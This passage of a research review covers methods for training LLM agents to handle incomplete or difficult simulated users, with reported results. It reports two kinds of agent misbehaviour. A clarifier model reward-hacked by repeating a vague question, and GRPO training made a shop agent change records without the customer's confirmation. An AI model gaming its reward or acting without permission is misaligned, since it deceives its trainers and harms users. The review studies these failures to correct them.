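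The simulated user, played by gpt-oss-120b, writes ordinary cooperative replies. A program then gives each sentence a 0%, 20% or 40% chance of being replaced with the word "inaudible". The user doesn't know that anything was lost, so its goal, knowledge and manner stay the same, and only the amount that reaches the agent changes. The agents are Qwen3.5 models with 2 and 4 billion parameters, and the tasks are τ²-Bench's shop tasks and ToolWOZ, a set of travel and restaurant bookings.

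The basic training method is called GRPO. The agent attempts each task eight times, and each attempt gets the score

A = (R − μ) / σ,

where R is its reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. Training makes the steps of attempts with positive scores more likely and those of attempts with negative scores less likely.

With this method, training with incomplete replies didn't help. On ToolWOZ with 40% of sentences lost, the 4-billion-parameter agent succeeded in 74.8% of runs after training with incomplete replies and 74.6% after training with complete ones. Mixing the three levels or increasing the losses gradually made no difference beyond chance.

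Prompting the agent to ask more didn't help either. It asked five times as often after a lost sentence, but success changed by less than 2 points. To find out why, Bao and colleagues went back to 150 moments in ToolWOZ conversations where the agent seemed to have missed something it needed. Restoring the lost reply raised the reward by 11.0 points. Asking the user once, at that moment, to repeat it recovered 41% of that gain overall, and 25% in the 105 cases where an audit confirmed that a necessary booking detail was missing. Asking after every lost sentence recovered only 12%, so a well-timed question helped more than asking routinely.

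### Giving credit to the right step

GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same score, so a useful question and a pointless repeated search get equal credit. Bao and colleagues' method, STAGPO, compares individual steps. Before each action, the agent writes a hidden note of what the task needs, what is missing and what its recent tool calls returned. A program uses these notes to find steps that started from the same situation in different attempts at the same task.

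In the researchers' example, three attempts have reached the point where the agent knows the area, the type of food and the party size but not the day. Two ask for the day and later book the restaurant. The third tries to book without it and fails. Four of the eight attempts at the task succeed, so under GRPO each successful attempt scores +1 and each failed one −1. STAGPO adds a second term for the step itself:

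A_step = (G − Ḡ) / σ.

G is the attempt's final reward, reduced by 5% for every turn still to come, and Ḡ is the average G of the three attempts. Here Ḡ is 0.544 and σ is 0.5. The failed attempt has a G of 0, so its premature booking gets another −1.09, for a total of −2.09. The two questions about the day get an average of about +0.54 on top of their +1, and the one that led to a booking sooner gets more.

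The table shows the 4-billion-parameter agent's success rates in percent, with complete replies and with 40% of sentences lost.

| Training | ToolWOZ, complete | ToolWOZ, 40% lost | τ² shop, complete | τ² shop, 40% lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 69.0 | 46.7 | 32.0 |
| GRPO, complete replies | 85.5 | 74.6 | 53.9 | 41.2 |
| GRPO, 40% lost | 85.9 | 74.8 | 47.1 | 39.2 |
| STAGPO, complete replies | 88.1 | 80.8 | 45.8 | 39.6 |
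| STAGPO, 40% lost | 87.1 | 81.5 | 51.0 | 42.7 |

On ToolWOZ, STAGPO improved performance with incomplete replies and did not reduce it with complete ones. But most of the gain came from the training method, since a STAGPO agent that had never trained with incomplete replies handled them almost as well (80.8%). The STAGPO agents also had a short warm-up on 33 successful conversations. GRPO with the same warm-up reached 77.2%, so STAGPO's gain in a fair comparison is 4.3 points instead of 6.7.

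These results come from single training runs, but the researchers also trained the smaller agent three times with each method on incomplete replies. The STAGPO agents scored between 75.7% and 77.4%, and the GRPO agents, trained without the warm-up, scored between 69.1% and 75.2%. The shop results are weaker evidence, because the STAGPO agents were tested on only 24 tasks and the GRPO agents on 34.

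STAGPO doesn't seem to make the agent ask much more of users. The smaller agent needed 5.9 user replies per ToolWOZ conversation, about the same as with GRPO (5.8). But Bao and colleagues found that ordinary GRPO training on the shop tasks made the agent more likely to act without receiving permission. When the customer's "yes" to a change was lost, the untrained agent asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18% of the time. After training with complete replies, it went ahead 78% of the time. The reward depended only on the final database, so training didn't reward waiting for permission. A company that trains an agent this way should include the required confirmations in the reward.

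The improvement on ToolWOZ carried over to a milder rate of loss that the agent wasn't trained on. But gpt-oss-120b played the user throughout, and the word "inaudible" always marked where something was missing, a clue the agent wouldn't get from a customer who leaves out a fact.

### Teaching an agent to ask useful questions

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, left the agent alone and trained a second model, the clarifier, to ask questions for it. After each tool call, the clarifier reads the conversation and either asks the user one question or stays silent. Its reward depends on how much the answer reveals about the user's goal:

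R = (1/L) × [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)].

G is the text of the true goal, L is its length in tokens, x is the conversation so far, Q is the question and A is the answer. P is the probability that the clarifier's own model assigns to G. The reward is positive if the goal is easier to predict after the answer, and 0 for silence.

In one case, a customer wants to exchange black size 6 trainers for grey size 10 ones and use a gift card. If the clarifier asks how she wants to pay, she gives the card's number, and the average log probability rises from −3.26 to −2.62, a reward of about 0.65. If it asks her to confirm that she wants the grey pair, she repeats what she has already said, and the reward is −0.05, which is worse than if it had asked nothing.

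In early training runs, however, the clarifier learned to ask the same vague question again and again. The failure developed as follows:

1. The clarifier asked something like "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?"
2. The cooperative simulated user, whose prompt told it to reveal its goal gradually, took this as a cue to give the next part.
3. The new facts made the true goal easier to predict, so the question earned a high reward.
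4. Training made the question more likely in every conversation, because it worked without the clarifier having to identify what was missing.
5. The clarifier settled into repeating it, and did poorly in harder cases where it needed to ask for a particular fact.

This is an example of reward hacking, where a model learns to score well without gaining the intended skill. Deng and colleagues prevented it by training with a stricter simulated user, who answers specific questions but responds to vague ones with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked."

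The stricter user can make a run invalid by contradicting its own goal, as Yusuf Rossi would if he answered "No, that's all" when the agent checked his list of items. Another reply in the same prompt, "Could you be more specific?", also avoids rewarding a lazy question, but without misleading the agent.

Deng and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter clarifier on τ-bench shop conversations and tested it with five agents on 115 other shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. The tests used τ-bench's ordinary cooperative user. The average success rate rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with gains of 1.4 points on shop tasks and 5.4 on airline tasks. All five agents improved in both domains, so the skill seems to carry over to new agents and a new domain. The average gives the two domains equal weight, and weighting every task equally reduces the gain to about 2.6 points.

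Missing information was only a small part of these agents' difficulties. The Qwen3-8B agent solved only 18% of the tasks when the user stated everything at the start, compared with 15.4% when the user gave information gradually, as usual, and there was no clarifier.

The trained clarifier asked fairly few questions, an average of 1.2 per task. In the tests with Qwen3-8B, training reduced the average from 4.2 to 1.3. But a question that follows a tool call can come too late. In one airline case, the customer had a $600 budget, and the clarifier asked what it covered only after the agent had upgraded the booking. Deng and colleagues didn't test the clarifier with difficult users or with people.

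### Simulated users trained for practice

The simulated users in these experiments were prompted models with one change to their behaviour. For MIMESIS, Phan and colleagues first trained a user simulator and then used it to train agents. They took the simulator's 13 difficult behaviours from ThoughtTrace, a collection of 2,155 conversations in which people also noted why they sent a message and what they thought of the reply. GPT-5.6 labelled the behaviours and merged similar ones.

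| Kind of difficulty | Behaviours |
|---|---|
| Withholding | Judges answers by a standard he hasn't mentioned; refuses or only half answers questions; leaves out facts and then blames the agent |
| Changing requirements | Adds demands after the agent has made progress; switches to another goal; rules out the options a solution relies on; contradicts himself |
| Pressure | Insists on something impossible; complains without saying what is wrong; belittles the agent |
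| Other | Treats a false claim as fact; drops a request unfinished; puts too many demands into one message |

Unmentioned standards were the most common category, with 285 cases, compared with 94 for added demands. Such a standard can appear in a user's private notes even when the user never states it in the conversation.

To learn these behaviours, the simulator plays customers in support conversations and receives the reward

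r = (2.0e + 1.5p + 1.0n + 0.5c) / 5,

where GPT-5.5 judges whether the behaviour appears (e), whether it comes at a suitable moment (p), whether it sounds natural (n) and whether it fits the facts of the case (c). The reward is halved if the simulator describes the behaviour instead of showing it. In a third of these conversations, the customer has no assigned behaviour.

Consistency with the facts has the smallest weight. If each score runs from 0 to 1, a customer who shows the behaviour perfectly but contradicts the case still gets 0.9 overall. Evaluators who use MIMESIS should therefore check task integrity separately.

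Phan and colleagues then trained one agent with MIMESIS and another with GPT-5.5 as the user, and tested both with nine other simulators in eight environments, three of them new to the agents. The agent trained with MIMESIS scored 29.54 on average, and the one trained with GPT-5.5 scored 26.10. The MIMESIS-trained agent scored higher with all nine simulators, by 1.46 to 4.55 points.

Adding feedback from a coaching model during training raised the average to 31.09. MIMESIS writes a private thought before each user message. The coaching model reads the thought and the message, then writes a short note on how the agent's previous reply could have been better. Training reinforces the words in that reply that the agent would have been more likely to choose with the note. After training, the agent works without notes.

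This is the best evidence that gains can carry over to other simulators. It doesn't show that the 13 behaviours caused those gains, because MIMESIS also learned from millions of messages written by real people. Training a second version of MIMESIS in the same way but without the 13 behaviours would separate their effect from that of the real messages. The scores also don't measure how many questions the agents asked.

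All nine test users were simulators, so the benefit for people is unknown. Phan and colleagues argue that ordinary simulators make tasks too easy, because a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 82–84% of τ-bench runs with these simulators and 63.6% with people. But the Sim2Real study reported the same 63.6% for people talking to a GPT-5.2 agent. If Phan and colleagues took their figure from that study, part of the gap may come from GPT-5.5 being the stronger agent.

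### Keeping a record of current requirements

When users change their goals, an agent also has to stop following old requirements. Zhang, Cao and colleagues, who built the IntentFlux benchmark, address this with StateForge, which keeps an explicit record of what the user currently wants. StateForge raised the mean score from 0.367 to 0.467.

In the Boston hotel booking, the parking entry would be removed from the record when the customer says she is coming by train, and her new dates would replace the old ones. The agent can then plan from the current entries without working out from the whole conversation which requirements still apply.

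But deleting the parking entry doesn't remove the list of hotels the agent has already found with that filter. The record would also have to note which requirements each result depended on, so that the agent knows to search again. The record also can't capture a change the user hasn't mentioned, or undo a booking the agent has already made.

The record's accuracy also depends on the model that writes it. In a rough test by Bao and colleagues, 4-billion-parameter agents wrongly listed as missing more than half of the details they had already received, compared with only 2% for gpt-oss-120b. Writing notes without using them to compare steps didn't help their smaller agent. With 40% of sentences lost, it succeeded in 60.1% of ToolWOZ runs with notes and 62.5% without.

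StateForge's gain needs to be replicated, because Qwen3.5-122B's IntentFlux scores varied between experiments by more than the size of the gain. A mean score also doesn't show whether the agent asks more questions to keep its record up to date, or whether the method works with users who change their minds in other ways.

### Keeping training and test users apart

To find out whether a fix will work with new users, an evaluator should split the simulated users into training and test sets before training starts, as researchers already do with tasks. Changing one thing at a time between tests shows what the agent has learned.

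| Test user | If the gain disappears here |
|---|---|
| Same behaviours and simulator backbone, new tasks | The agent learned the training tasks |
| Same behaviours, different backbone | It learned how one model writes |
| New behaviours, same backbone | It learned responses to particular behaviours |
| New behaviours, different backbone | The gain doesn't survive both changes together |
| People | It learned to deal with simulators |

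Test users should behave in different kinds of ways from the users the agent practised with. If the agent practised with impatient customers, a customer who silently changes the goal is a stronger test than a ruder impatient one. The evaluator also needs a separate group of users for choosing between versions of the agent during training. An evaluator who uses the test users for this will favour whichever version happens to suit them.

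An agent trained with difficult users should be compared with at least two others, the original agent and one that had the same amount of training with cooperative users only. Without the second, an evaluator could mistake the effect of extra training for the effect of difficult users. Each kind of training should also be run at least three times, because three GRPO agents with identical settings differed by 6.1 points in Bao and colleagues' experiment.

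Developers should also test every agent with cooperative users, including some who state everything in the first message. Counting how often the agent asks these users for facts they have already given shows whether it now asks too many questions. Developers can check the tool log to see whether the agent still waits for a "yes" before changing a record. Searching again for the persona that most harms the repaired agent's performance is also worthwhile, because the old one may no longer expose the agent's main weakness.

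A final test with people needs to be fairly large. If about 70% of conversations succeed, the test needs roughly 330 conversations with each version of the agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gain. Detecting a 5-point gain, about the size of STAGPO's on ToolWOZ, would take roughly 1,300 with each version.
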